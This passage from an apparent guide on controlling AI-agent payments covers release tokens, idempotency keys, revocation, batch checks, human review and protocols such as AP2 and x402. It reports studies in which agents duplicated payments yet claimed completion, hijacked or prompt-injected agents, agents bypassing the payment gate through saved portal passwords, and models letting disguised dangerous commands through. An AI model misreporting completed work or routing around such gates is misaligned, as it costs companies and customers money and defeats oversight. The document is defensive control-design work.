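The adapter therefore needs a record of which payments are in doubt. Das recommends marking the token "used, pending" before sending and "sent" afterwards. If the adapter restarts and finds a row still pending, it must check what happened to that payment before doing anything else.

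The adapter can check the outcome by sending the bank a status query with the payment's reference number. A reply of "paid" or "rejected" settles the matter, but "not found" leaves it open because the instruction may still be on its way.

It is safer for the adapter to attach an idempotency key, a unique label, to the instruction. A service that supports such keys carries out an instruction with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the adapter can resend the instruction with the same key whatever happened to the first attempt.

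Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how nine recent models handle lost replies and similar faults. The 25,930 runs used six simulated services, including one for billing. These are the results for the six strongest models:

| What went wrong | Runs in which the agent duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
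| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strong models usually checked the service's records before retrying, which worked when the action had already taken effect. When the request was still in progress, they found no record of it and sent it again, and both requests went through.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. The first request may have been lost or only delayed, and until a delayed request takes effect, every check returns the same answer in both cases. An agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the job, so it will also resend a delayed one if the delay is long enough.

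Waiting before the check helps if the company knows the longest possible delay. When Li fixed the delay at 90 seconds, a two-minute wait produced the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li made every service accept them, the models attached keys in 98% of runs without being specifically told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. These results are a good reason to let the adapter choose the key instead of the agent, though the simulation cannot predict how often a company's bank will time out.

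*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) creates the key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. This is risky for payments because a retry gets a new key if it falls in the next block of time or comes from a different agent. If the adapter bases the key on the approval's reference number instead, the key stays the same in both cases.

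If the bank accepts no keys, the adapter should hold the payment until an employee gets a definite answer from the bank. Li's results support this. On services that offered no way to check, the strong models duplicated only 13% of actions, because they usually asked a human operator. On services with records they could check, they duplicated about 30% of the actions that had no key.

### Two tokens for one approval

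A company can pay twice even if its agent uses each token only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. The first token works, but the reply gets lost. The agent asks again, and the issuer signs a second token because the payment looks approved. The agent uses that token too, transferring $1,000 in total.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat a request by running models from three families through 10,152 simulated high-risk actions with uncertain results. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of all runs, and in 58% of runs where the reply was lost. An issuer that tracked only token numbers signed a new token for every repeated request.

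The issuer can prevent duplicate payments by keeping a permanent record of each approval and the number of payments it allows, normally one. A repeated request then returns the existing record and its idempotency key instead of creating new authority. Xu and colleagues tested these records with a signed token and with a reference to a record on the server. Both versions prevented every duplicate, so the protection came from the records rather than the token. It also depended on the receiving service honouring idempotency keys, and duplicates returned when they tested a service that did not.

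All the company's adapters have to share these records. Wang notes that two regional gates with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same token. Naming one adapter in the token prevents this if every adapter has a unique name.

### A mandate revoked while a token is live

Suppose that at 10:19, one minute before a payment is due, the security team discovers that a thief has hijacked the invoice agent, and the team revokes the agent's mandate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that what revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed.

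| Stage of the payment | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| No token yet | The issuer refuses to sign one |
| Token signed but unused | The adapter refuses the payment, if it learns of the revocation in time |
| Token used, but the payment is not yet final | The company can ask the bank to stop it, which may work for a batch transfer |
| Payment final | The company can only ask for the money back |

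In the second stage, a revocation can race with the adapter's use of the token. Xu and colleagues record both events in one ledger, so that one always comes first. The payment cannot start if the revocation comes first, but it continues if the adapter has already used the token. In 28,200 such races, they found no payment that started after its revocation.

Das uses a counter that goes up with every revocation or change to the list of risky payees. A token signed at counter 4 fails once the counter reaches 5. This method is easy to implement, but each increase invalidates every unused token, including those for legitimate payments, and the issuer has to sign replacements. If tokens last only seconds, few will be waiting to be used at any moment.

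The adapter also needs the current counter. Wang points out that if a gate has an old copy, the old token will still match it and the payment will go through. The token's expiry is then the only remaining limit. A ten-second token leaves at most ten seconds of exposure, while the token in the example, signed at 10:03, could work until 10:30.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, recommends recording how long a revocation took to spread and which actions finished before it arrived. If the revocation took longer than the declared limit to spread, a person takes over.

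Software cannot decide what to do with payments that the agent prepared before the revocation and a manager has already approved. If the mandate simply expired, those payments are probably fine. If a thief controlled the agent, the company should hold all of them, because the manager may have approved them based on evidence the thief chose.

### A batch in which one line changes

Companies often pay many suppliers in one file. Suppose a manager approves a batch of 60 payments totalling $412,000, and someone then changes the account number on one line.

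If the company hashes the whole file, one bad line makes the adapter refuse the batch, and the other 59 suppliers wait. Hashing each line lets the adapter send those 59 payments and hold the bad one. A signature on the file shows only who sent it, and Das treats each line as a separate payment that needs its own authority.

If each line is hashed separately, the adapter would reject an extra line because no approval covers it. But it might not detect a missing line, so the batch approval should also contain the full list of line hashes. Each line needs its own reference number, since two lines may otherwise be identical.

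For a batch of payments, the EU's dynamic linking rule requires the authentication code to be specific to the total amount and to the payees. If someone swaps the amounts for two payees, so that the one owed $900 gets $9,000 and the one owed $9,000 gets $900, the total and the list of payees stay the same. The code would still match, but the hashes of both lines would change.

### Payments that bypass the gate

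A gate on one route has no effect on a payment that takes another. Das counts a component as the gate only if nobody can skip it.

Most companies have several other ways to send payments, such as the bank's web portal, a folder for uploading payment files, an old script with its own bank login, and company cards. Suppliers may also have permission to collect money by direct debit, in which case the company sends no instruction. An agent that can use a web browser and finds a saved portal password can bypass the adapter.

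When a company installs an adapter, it should replace the old bank credentials so that forgotten copies stop working. It should also block the agent's network access to the bank and, if the bank offers this, restrict payment instructions to the adapter's own credential. Employees can keep using the portal with two-person approval. Das suggests starting with one payment route and keeping a list of the routes that still lack a gate, each with a date for closing it. The accountant who reconciles the bank statement can try to match each debit to a used token, because a debit without one took another route.

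A wrong label can have the same effect as a second route. In one test, Xu and colleagues put a read-only label on tools that make changes, so the control software no longer treated them as dangerous. Unsafe actions then went ahead in 97.1% of 9,584 cases.

The private signing key needs at least as much protection as the bank credentials, because anyone who has it can create valid tokens for any payment. It should be on a different machine from the agent, preferably in a hardware device that signs without revealing the key.

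### Tests of Authority-Inference Separation

Gong and colleagues tested their design on the 48 scripted scenarios introduced in the section on approval records. The scenarios cover corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Each area has nine attacks, two valid actions, and one case in which the payment succeeds but the purchased service never arrives.

| Design | Attacks accepted, of 36 | Reused tokens or approvals accepted, of 4 | Changed recipients or routes accepted, of 8 | Valid actions accepted, of 8 |
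|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach the payment software directly | 36 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Rules checked once, in the software that directs the agent | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Separate control system with release tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the four cases of non-delivery, the first two designs marked the work complete once the money had gone out, while the third kept each case open for someone to resolve.

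The group wrote both the attacks and the software and used no live language model. The zero follows partly from the design, because an adapter that compares hashes will always refuse a changed recipient unless its code has a bug. The result shows the mechanism works as specified on these cases. The tests did not include stolen signing keys, simultaneous requests, a compromised control system or slow revocation, and eight valid actions are too few to estimate how often the design would block legitimate payments.

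The group also examined real payments made with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services. In the payments they studied, the payer signs an authorization that contains the recipient, the amount, a validity period and a one-time number, much like a release token. The group collected 1,700 recent transactions from Base, a public blockchain, and found 1,193 successful payments of this type. The payments were tiny, with a median of 10 cents, a maximum of $25 and a total of about $471.

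Anyone can confirm from the blockchain that such a payment matches its signed authorization, but not whether an agent or a person started the payment, or whether the buyer received the service. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about x402 as a whole. It still shows that a payment system can check this kind of authorization for each payment, at least for very small amounts.

### Jing's tests on computer operations

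Exact, single-use approvals can protect actions other than payments. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the independent researcher Qishuai Jing placed a gate between an agent and a Windows computer on which the agent could run commands and change files. Jing tested the gate on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file.

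Jing first tried written instructions alone, telling three models to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models then judged 150 of the cases, five times each. On 59 disguised operations, Claude Opus 5 let through 90%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Jing counted a request for confirmation as letting the operation through, assuming the agent would approve its own request, so the figures overstate the risk where a person answers such requests.

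Jing then ran the cases through increasingly strict software, using the same assumption. The table covers the 117 disguised operations that could actually run.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of each command | 43.6% |
| Full gate with approvals and a log | 30.8% |
| Full gate that also verifies the exact bytes before running them | 30.8% |
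| The same gate inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox restricts which parts of the computer a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. The sandbox accounts for the fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, so not all of the improvement came from the gate. The nearest equivalent in payments is a limit enforced by the bank, which still applies when the company's own gate makes a mistake.

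Verifying the exact bytes helped against misused approvals but not against disguised operations. An early version of the gate checked only the description of an approved file, so someone could replace the contents after approval. Checking the actual bytes just before running them raised the share of approval attacks the gate blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Making each approval valid only once raised the share of replays it blocked from 77.8% to 100%. These results are the most relevant to payments because they measure the two protections a release token provides.

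The complete system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). In all six cases, the gate allowed the task but the sandbox blocked it, because the two had different lists of permitted folders. A company would have the same problem if its policy engine allowed payments of up to $50,000 but its bank blocked any above $40,000.

Jing also found that the log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of them with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns eliminated the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. If a payment system lost the record that marks a token as used, the adapter might accept the token again.

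The 7.7% figure comes partly from a software model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those succeeded, or 7.6%. The rates are almost the same, but the model had predicted that five entirely different attacks would succeed. The tests also exposed four bugs in the gate that Jing's design reviews had missed, including the reusable approvals. A company should therefore use a test account to attack its own gate with altered payments and used tokens before connecting it to real money.

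## When a person must decide, and whether the review works

A release gate can ensure that the company sends exactly the payment the finance manager approved, but not that the manager was right to approve it. The company therefore has to decide which payments need a person's judgment and find out whether reviewers catch mistakes.

### What should send a payment to a person

Escalation means sending a payment proposal to a person because the rules do not allow automatic release. It is most useful when the person can get information that is unavailable to the software.

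| Trigger | Why the software cannot settle it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| High value | The rules may have a gap, and a mistake would be expensive | Confirm that the company ordered and received the goods |
| New payee | There is no payment history to compare with | Check that the business exists and confirm its account by phone |
| Changed bank details | A genuine change and a theft can produce the same request | Call the supplier on a number the company already had |
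| Irreversible payment | The company may be unable to recover the money | Ask whether a slower, reversible route would do |
| Conflicting evidence | The documents disagree, and any of them may be wrong | Ask the warehouse or the employee who placed the order |
| Unusual route | A new bank, network or currency may have a good reason or none | Find out who chose the route and why |
| Mandate exceeded | Nobody has given the agent power over this payment | Refuse, or prepare the payment separately |

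Payment value is the easiest trigger to set but a poor guide on its own. A $60,000 rent payment to the same landlord as last month is probably safer than a $9,000 payment to an account added yesterday. A lower threshold makes sense when the payment is hard to reverse or the payee is new.

Conflicting evidence needs a firm rule because an agent may resolve the conflict on its own. Suppose the $48,200 invoice charges for 100 parts at $482 each, but the warehouse received only 80, worth $38,560. The agent might assume the other 20 are on their way and propose paying the full amount. The policy engine should compare the quantities and escalate any difference to a person, whatever explanation the agent offers.

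When a payment exceeds the agent's mandate, a reviewer's approval should not extend it. If the company still wants to pay, an employee with enough authority can enter the payment, and a colleague can check it as usual.

Some systems also escalate to a person when the model reports low confidence. As with SAFR's probabilistic controls, the score should be used only to add caution, because an agent that has accepted a forged invoice as genuine may still report high confidence.

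### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

On 15 October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final practices for adopting AI responsibly. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists four practices for governing AI across an institution and eight for managing each use of it. The tenth is human oversight in proportion to the system's risk, complexity and autonomy.

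The FSB presents the practices as a voluntary framework that institutions can adapt to their size and risks, not as binding international standards. Banks still have to follow national law.

In June, the FSB consulted on a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB then strengthened the recommendations on agents because of feedback, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. The table compares the draft with the final version as CNA describes it.

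| Subject | June draft | October final version |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of oversight | Appropriate to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use | More intensive oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses |
| When an agent needs approval | Firms define actions that need approval, such as high-risk steps or steps outside the agent's original scope | Firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
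| How firms should regard agents | Adapt staff controls so as to treat agents as "synthetic employees" | Recognize that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways |

The Greek technology publication Infocom reports that the final version still ties the intensity of oversight to the five factors in the draft.

Withdrawing the "synthetic employees" idea matters for payments because a good record is weaker evidence of future behavior for an agent than for a clerk. A company might raise a clerk's spending limit after a year without mistakes because it expects similar behavior the next year. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A company that relaxes its triggers after a good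 year should therefore restore them when it changes the model, tools or instructions.

The June draft was more specific about payments than the news summaries of the final version. It suggested human approval or dual authorization, in which two people must agree, for transactions "above a certain value", but did not specify the amount. It also suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems so that a person must carry out the payment.

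Banks and other firms wanted to keep this kind of discretion. In its July response, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the FSB to keep the practices principles-based and proportionate, and argued against turning them or the case studies into prescriptive requirements. The drawback is that two banks can follow the guidance while one reviews payments above $1,000 and the other only those above $1 million.

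### Before release, during a delay, or afterward

A person can approve a payment before release, cancel it during a delay, or review it after the money has gone. These arrangements differ most when the reviewer does nothing. A payment that requires approval stays blocked, while a delayed payment goes through when the delay ends.

A delay therefore works only if the alert reaches someone who has time to read it. A four-hour delay that starts at 18:00 on a Friday gives an office worker almost no chance to act, so the company should count working hours only. The delay must also come before the payment adapter contacts the bank, because an instant payment can't be cancelled once the adapter has sent it. When the delay ends, the policy engine should run its checks again before the issuer signs a release token.

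Reviewing a payment after it is made cannot stop it, but it can limit how long a problem continues. Suppose an agent may spend up to $3,000 a day on small purchases and an accountant reviews them every five days. A hijacked agent could spend $15,000 between reviews. If the company can't accept that loss, it needs a lower daily cap or more frequent reviews.

| Payment | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
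| $48,200 wire to a changed account | Approval before release, after a phone call | The company may not get the money back |
| $7,000 batch transfer to a regular supplier, matching an order | One working day's delay, with an alert to the employee who placed the order | The risk is low, and that employee may know of a problem with the delivery |
| $60 card payment for a software subscription | Review afterward, with a monthly sample | The company can dispute the charge, and a mistake costs little |
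| Monthly wages | Approval of the total and of every changed line before release | Most lines repeat, but a changed account could be theft |

Later review can also reveal patterns that are hard to see one payment at a time, such as a supplier whose invoices always fall just below the approval threshold. A company can combine the methods, for example by holding the first payment to a changed account for two days after a manager has approved it.

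### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment that sent out almost $900 million by mistake. No AI was involved. Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. It intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest.

Revlon was also rearranging part of the loan with some of the lenders. In Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, the easiest way to process this was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were paying it off. The software would then pay the lenders their interest, while staff directed the outstanding principal to a "wash account" to keep it inside the bank.

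To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund". They filled in only the "principal" field. The software's manual listed all three, but everyone involved believed one was enough.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval because it required three people. A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor there checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The manager saw the wash account in the principal field and replied that the principal was going to the wash account.

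Staff then saw a warning that funds "will be sent out of the bank" and had to choose whether to continue. They expected money to leave because they were paying interest. The warning did not give the amount or distinguish interest from principal, so it seemed to match the payment they intended. Citibank sent the principal out of its own funds.

The contractor who had entered the payment noticed the discrepancy the next day, and Citibank asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued.

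In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled for those lenders. Under a New York rule called discharge for value, a creditor that receives money it is owed may sometimes keep it if the creditor did not know the payment was a mistake. Furman found that the lenders had reasonably believed Revlon was repaying the loan early. The amounts matched to the cent what Revlon owed them.

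In September 2022 the federal appeals court overturned the decision. It held that the circumstances were suspicious enough that the lenders should have asked about the payment before treating the money as theirs. Revlon was in financial difficulty and had given no notice that it would repay early. The court also held that the rule did not apply because the loan was not due until 2023. Citibank could then recover the rest of the money, more than two years after sending it.

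The three approvals gave little protection because all three people misunderstood the same fields. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. *Automation Bias and Errors*, a 2000 laboratory study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, supports this concern. It found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to miss problems that an automated aid had failed to report.

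Citibank's mistaken payment suggests that the bank would have gained more from a different check than from another approver. A screen that showed almost $900 million leaving the bank, next to the $7.8 million due, would have made the mistake hard to miss. Software could also have blocked the payment because it exceeded the interest due. But one error can't show that approval by several people is useless. We hear about this payment because the procedure failed, and we don't know how many mistakes the procedure had caught.

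### What the reviewer should see

The screen should show the payee and amount from the fields that the software hashes, not from the agent's summary. Otherwise the reviewer may approve a summary that does not match the payment.

When the finance manager opens a new proposal to pay account 9023, the screen could show this:

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Leaving the company | $48,200.00 from account 3308, by wire |
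| Receiving account | 9023, with the account holder's name as the bank reports it, if the bank offers this service |
| What changed | The supplier's account changed from 4417 to 9023 at 10:05 today, with the name of the person or program that changed it |
| Why it needs review | Changed bank details, irreversible route |
| Documents | The original invoice, the order and the warehouse record |
| Phone check | Not done |
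| Choices | Approve, refuse, or hold and ask a question |

The agent's explanation can appear below these facts, clearly labeled. The software should not let invoice text control the layout, because a forged invoice might contain a line that looks like an official "bank details verified" message.

The documents should come from the company's own systems, not from the agent. A list of changes saves the reviewer from comparing long account numbers by eye. If nothing relevant has changed, the screen should show that.

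The reviewer also needs to be able to refuse. The June FSB draft describes meaningful oversight as giving people enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A manager who can click "refuse" but has to explain every late payment to an angry sales director has little incentive to do so. The company can make refusal easier by letting the reviewer hold a payment with one click and assigning the follow-up to someone else. It should also avoid a timer that approves the payment if nobody answers.

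### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output with less checking than it needs. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention as requests pile up. The two are hard to tell apart, because someone who approves quickly may trust the agent, be tired, or both.

In a randomized trial reported in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the model's advice on three cases. Although all the doctors had been trained in using AI, those who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who did not.

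The effort needed to reject an answer also affects how well people review. For the 2025 study *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-suggested labels. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. Financial rewards for accuracy had no consistent effect. This raises some doubt about the FSB draft's suggestion to counter automation bias with performance measures that reward good oversight decisions.

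Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In most companies, bad payments probably make up less than 1% of the total. Comparing an invoice with an order is a different task from visual search, so these miss rates do not apply to it directly. But a reviewer who has approved 500 good payments in a row may well expect the next one to be good too.

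Evidence about people approving agents' actions comes mainly from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. In a separate analysis that year, the company found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many were still supervising it, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step.

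These are a company's figures about its own product, and a bad code edit is usually easier to undo than a wire transfer. The 93% approval rate also does not prove that people approve carelessly, because most of the requests may have been fine. To judge whether its reviewers are careless, a company has to know how they respond to requests they should refuse.

### How to measure a checkpoint

The best way to find out whether the review works is to plant errors, as a company would to test a pair of automated checkers. A tester mixes bad proposals with real ones and counts how many of the bad ones the reviewers refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

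Suppose reviewers see 2,000 genuine proposals in a month and 50 planted bad ones. They refuse 38 of the bad ones, which gives a catch rate of 76%. Breaking the result down by type of error is more useful:

| Planted error | Number | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Wrong amount | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Invoice does not match the delivery | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| All | 50 | 38 | 76% |

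The reviewers in this invented example check the payment details well but seldom compare the invoice with the delivery. The company could show them the invoiced and delivered quantities side by side, or let software compare the two.

With only 50 tests, a measured catch rate of 76% (38 of 50) has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%, so a rise to 80% the next month might be chance. Planting errors also makes bad payments more common than usual, which may keep reviewers more alert, so the real catch rate could be lower than the measured one.

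The catch rate is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. The company should track several other measures alongside it:

- False refusals are legitimate payments that the reviewer stopped. If reviewers refuse 60 of the 2,000 genuine proposals and all 60 turn out to be fine, the rate is 3%.
- Changed decisions are real payments that the review correctly stopped or corrected after every automatic check had passed them. A payment that the software would have blocked anyway does not count.
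- Time per case shows whether reviewers could have read the documents. If a manager approves a payment with three attachments in four seconds, the manager almost certainly didn't read them. A long time proves little, because the manager may have been at lunch.

If reviewers change no decisions in a month, they may be inattentive, or there may have been nothing to catch. The planted errors help distinguish these two cases. If reviewers catch nearly all of them but rarely change a real decision, the company may be escalating too many safe payments.

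The June FSB draft recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, and those whose overrides suggest a wider problem with the agent. The company can also test for automation bias by hiding the agent's recommendation from half of the reviewers, chosen at random. If those reviewers catch more of the planted errors, the recommendation is making the review worse.

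The tests must not be able to move money. The token issuer should keep a list, hidden from reviewers, of the planted proposals and refuse to sign a token for any of them. As a backup, the test accounts should belong to the company. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which payments are tests.

### Should a person authorize every payment?

Some bankers and finance managers want a person to authorize every outgoing payment. A person can answer for the decision, and software can stop only the problems its rules anticipate. A manager may know that a project has been cancelled or that a supplier is in a dispute before anyone updates the system. If the payment becomes final in seconds, approval is the company's last chance to use that knowledge. The FSB draft partly supports this position, describing human approval of every AI decision as potentially appropriate where accuracy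 matters more than speed.

Critics reply that when almost every payment is good, broad review teaches reviewers that they can click "approve" without reading, and the company ends up with signatures that make the process look safer than it is. They argue that people should review only the cases where they have information or judgment that could change the outcome. The FSB's emphasis on risk-based triggers fits this approach better than broad review does.

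The disagreement is smaller than it looks because a person can authorize a payment without examining it. A manager can authorize a run of 60 payments totalling $412,000 after checking the total and looking closely at the three with new or changed accounts. A person has then authorized every payment, but the approval record should show which three the manager examined, so that an auditor does not assume the manager closely reviewed all 60.

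Examining every payment is probably sensible for a company that makes ten a week, but the evidence favours selective review for one that makes thousands. However, none of these studies compares the two policies on real payments. Selective review also takes less staff time, but it would have an advantage even if staff time were unlimited, because people tend to miss rare errors.

Selective review also needs a random sample of the payments released automatically, large enough to turn up bad ones that no trigger caught. If one in every 200 of these payments is bad, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. When a reviewer finds a bad payment, the company can add a rule or a trigger for that kind of mistake.

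## Agents that pay on a customer's behalf

When a customer's shopping agent requests a payment, the bank sees only the request and any evidence sent with it, because the customer, the agent's provider, the merchant and the bank are separate parties. Unlike a company that runs its own invoice agent, the bank can't read the agent's log, question the person who approved the payment or tighten the agent's rules before the next one.

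Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a concert ticket for up to $300, and the agent tries to pay $420. The customer set the limit in the agent provider's chat window, so the bank has no reason to stop the charge unless it receives the limit in a form it can verify. Verification also has to be quick. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) predicts that agents will work in groups and exist only briefly, so the parties responsible for them will have to issue and cancel credentials often.

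### The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open method for agents to prove what their users allowed. It has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. In April 2026, the alliance announced that it was using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard to write standards for payments that agents start (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

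The current version of AP2, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has checkout mandates, which cover the goods, and payment mandates, which cover the money. Either kind can be open, which means it sets limits in advance, or closed, which means it authorizes one finished purchase, much like a release token. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

| Mandate | Who signs it | What it fixes | Who verifies it |
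|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | The customer, or the agent's provider on the customer's behalf | Permitted merchants, items and quantities | Merchant |
| Open payment | The customer, or the agent's provider on the customer's behalf | Limits such as a price range, payees, cards, dates or a total budget | Credential provider, merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network |
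| Closed checkout | The customer or the agent's provider if the customer is present, otherwise the agent | The exact order, through a hash of the order that the merchant signed | Merchant |
| Closed payment | The customer or the agent's provider if the customer is present, otherwise the agent | Payee, amount, payment method and the hash of the same order | Credential provider, merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network |

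The credential provider is the service that holds the customer's payment details, such as a digital wallet. A customer who is present sees the final order and approves it, so the agent needs no open mandates. If the customer wants the agent to buy the ticket later, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, with the $300 limit and the agent's own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software and not a language model, shows them to the customer. The customer confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs.
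3. The agent finds a ticket, and the merchant signs the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If the price and payee are within the limits, it issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the order with the checkout mandates and submits the token. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that order.

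A $420 ticket should fail at step 5, before the merchant receives any means of payment. The merchant or credential provider can also send an agent back to get its customer's approval for the exact purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example that passes, in which the customer sets a limit of $200 for one hour and the agent spends $199.

### Gaps in the protocol

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the spending limit is $300, a hijacked agent can still choose a terrible seat at that price, but the verifiers should reject anything more expensive. But the agent drafts the limits, so if it writes $500 instead of $300, the customer has to notice this on the confirmation screen.

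The bank may also get weaker evidence than a customer's signature. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key after obtaining the customer's consent, so a bank that accepts such a mandate is relying on the provider's claim that the customer consented. One company may also play several or all of AP2's roles. If it supplied the agent, the confirmation screen and the wallet, it would be checking its own agent's purchases.

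AP2 also does not fully prevent an agent from using one permission twice. It forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 does not require them to. An agent with faulty software could therefore present the same $300 mandate to two merchants and buy two tickets. A credential provider could stop this by keeping a record of each mandate it has honoured, as a token issuer inside a company does with approvals.

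### Card-network schemes and x402

A credential can prove that a customer agreed to something without limiting what a merchant can charge. Existing schemes differ on this point.

Visa's and Mastercard's schemes concentrate on identifying the agent. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Visa adds agent credentials that banks can verify while they authorize a payment, and that Mastercard's tokens tie a particular agent to a customer's account and to what the customer authorized. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, adds that Visa requires providers of agents that make payments to register with it, authenticate the customer's instruction, keep records and enforce controls that match what the customer delegated. The agent's provider is therefore responsible for enforcing the $300 limit.

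Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 as a companion to AP2. Mastercard calls it a tamper-proof log of actions that users authorized, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Like any approval record, the log can help stop a charge only if someone checks it before the charge goes through. A common standard for cards is still some way off. EMVCo (2026), the technical body responsible for chip-card specifications, published a draft framework for agent payments in September and asked for comments.

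x402, the protocol from the section on the release gate, works differently because the payer signs the exact amount and recipient of each payment. Its name comes from the web status code 402, "payment required". When a program requests some data, the server replies with a price and an address for payment. The program signs the payment and sends the request again. The server or a service working for it then submits the transfer to a blockchain, usually in a stablecoin, and the program gets its data.

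Once an x402 payment is signed, the seller cannot raise the price. But the signature shows only that somebody had the wallet's key. If an agent holds the key, a hijacked agent can keep signing payments until the wallet is empty, and x402 has no equivalent of a card chargeback.

| Scheme | What it proves | Does it limit the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The customer, or the agent's provider, agreed to stated limits | Yes, if the verifiers check them |
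| Visa's agent rules | A registered provider authenticated the customer's instruction | Through controls that the provider must enforce |
| Mastercard's agent tokens | Which agent is acting for which account | Only if someone compares the charge with what the customer authorized |
| Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorized | Not by itself |
| x402 | The holder of the wallet's key signed this payment | Yes for each payment, but not for the agent's total spending |

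The schemes can also be used together. AP2 includes sample software in which an agent pays through x402 while the customer is away. This would combine the customer's limits with x402's exact amounts.

### Does anyone check the record?

Luitel argues that signed evidence is not enough, because someone has to check the customer's rule where the money moves. In the shirt example from the section on approval records, even a signed instruction not to buy would have changed nothing if the retailer had never looked at it.

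AP2's rules address part of this criticism. The merchant must verify the checkout mandate before completing the order, and the credential provider must verify the payment mandate before releasing a payment token. Ordinary software must do this checking, even if the merchant uses its own agent. But the rules bind only companies that adopt AP2, so an agent that pays with a saved card number on a site without AP2 goes through none of these checks.

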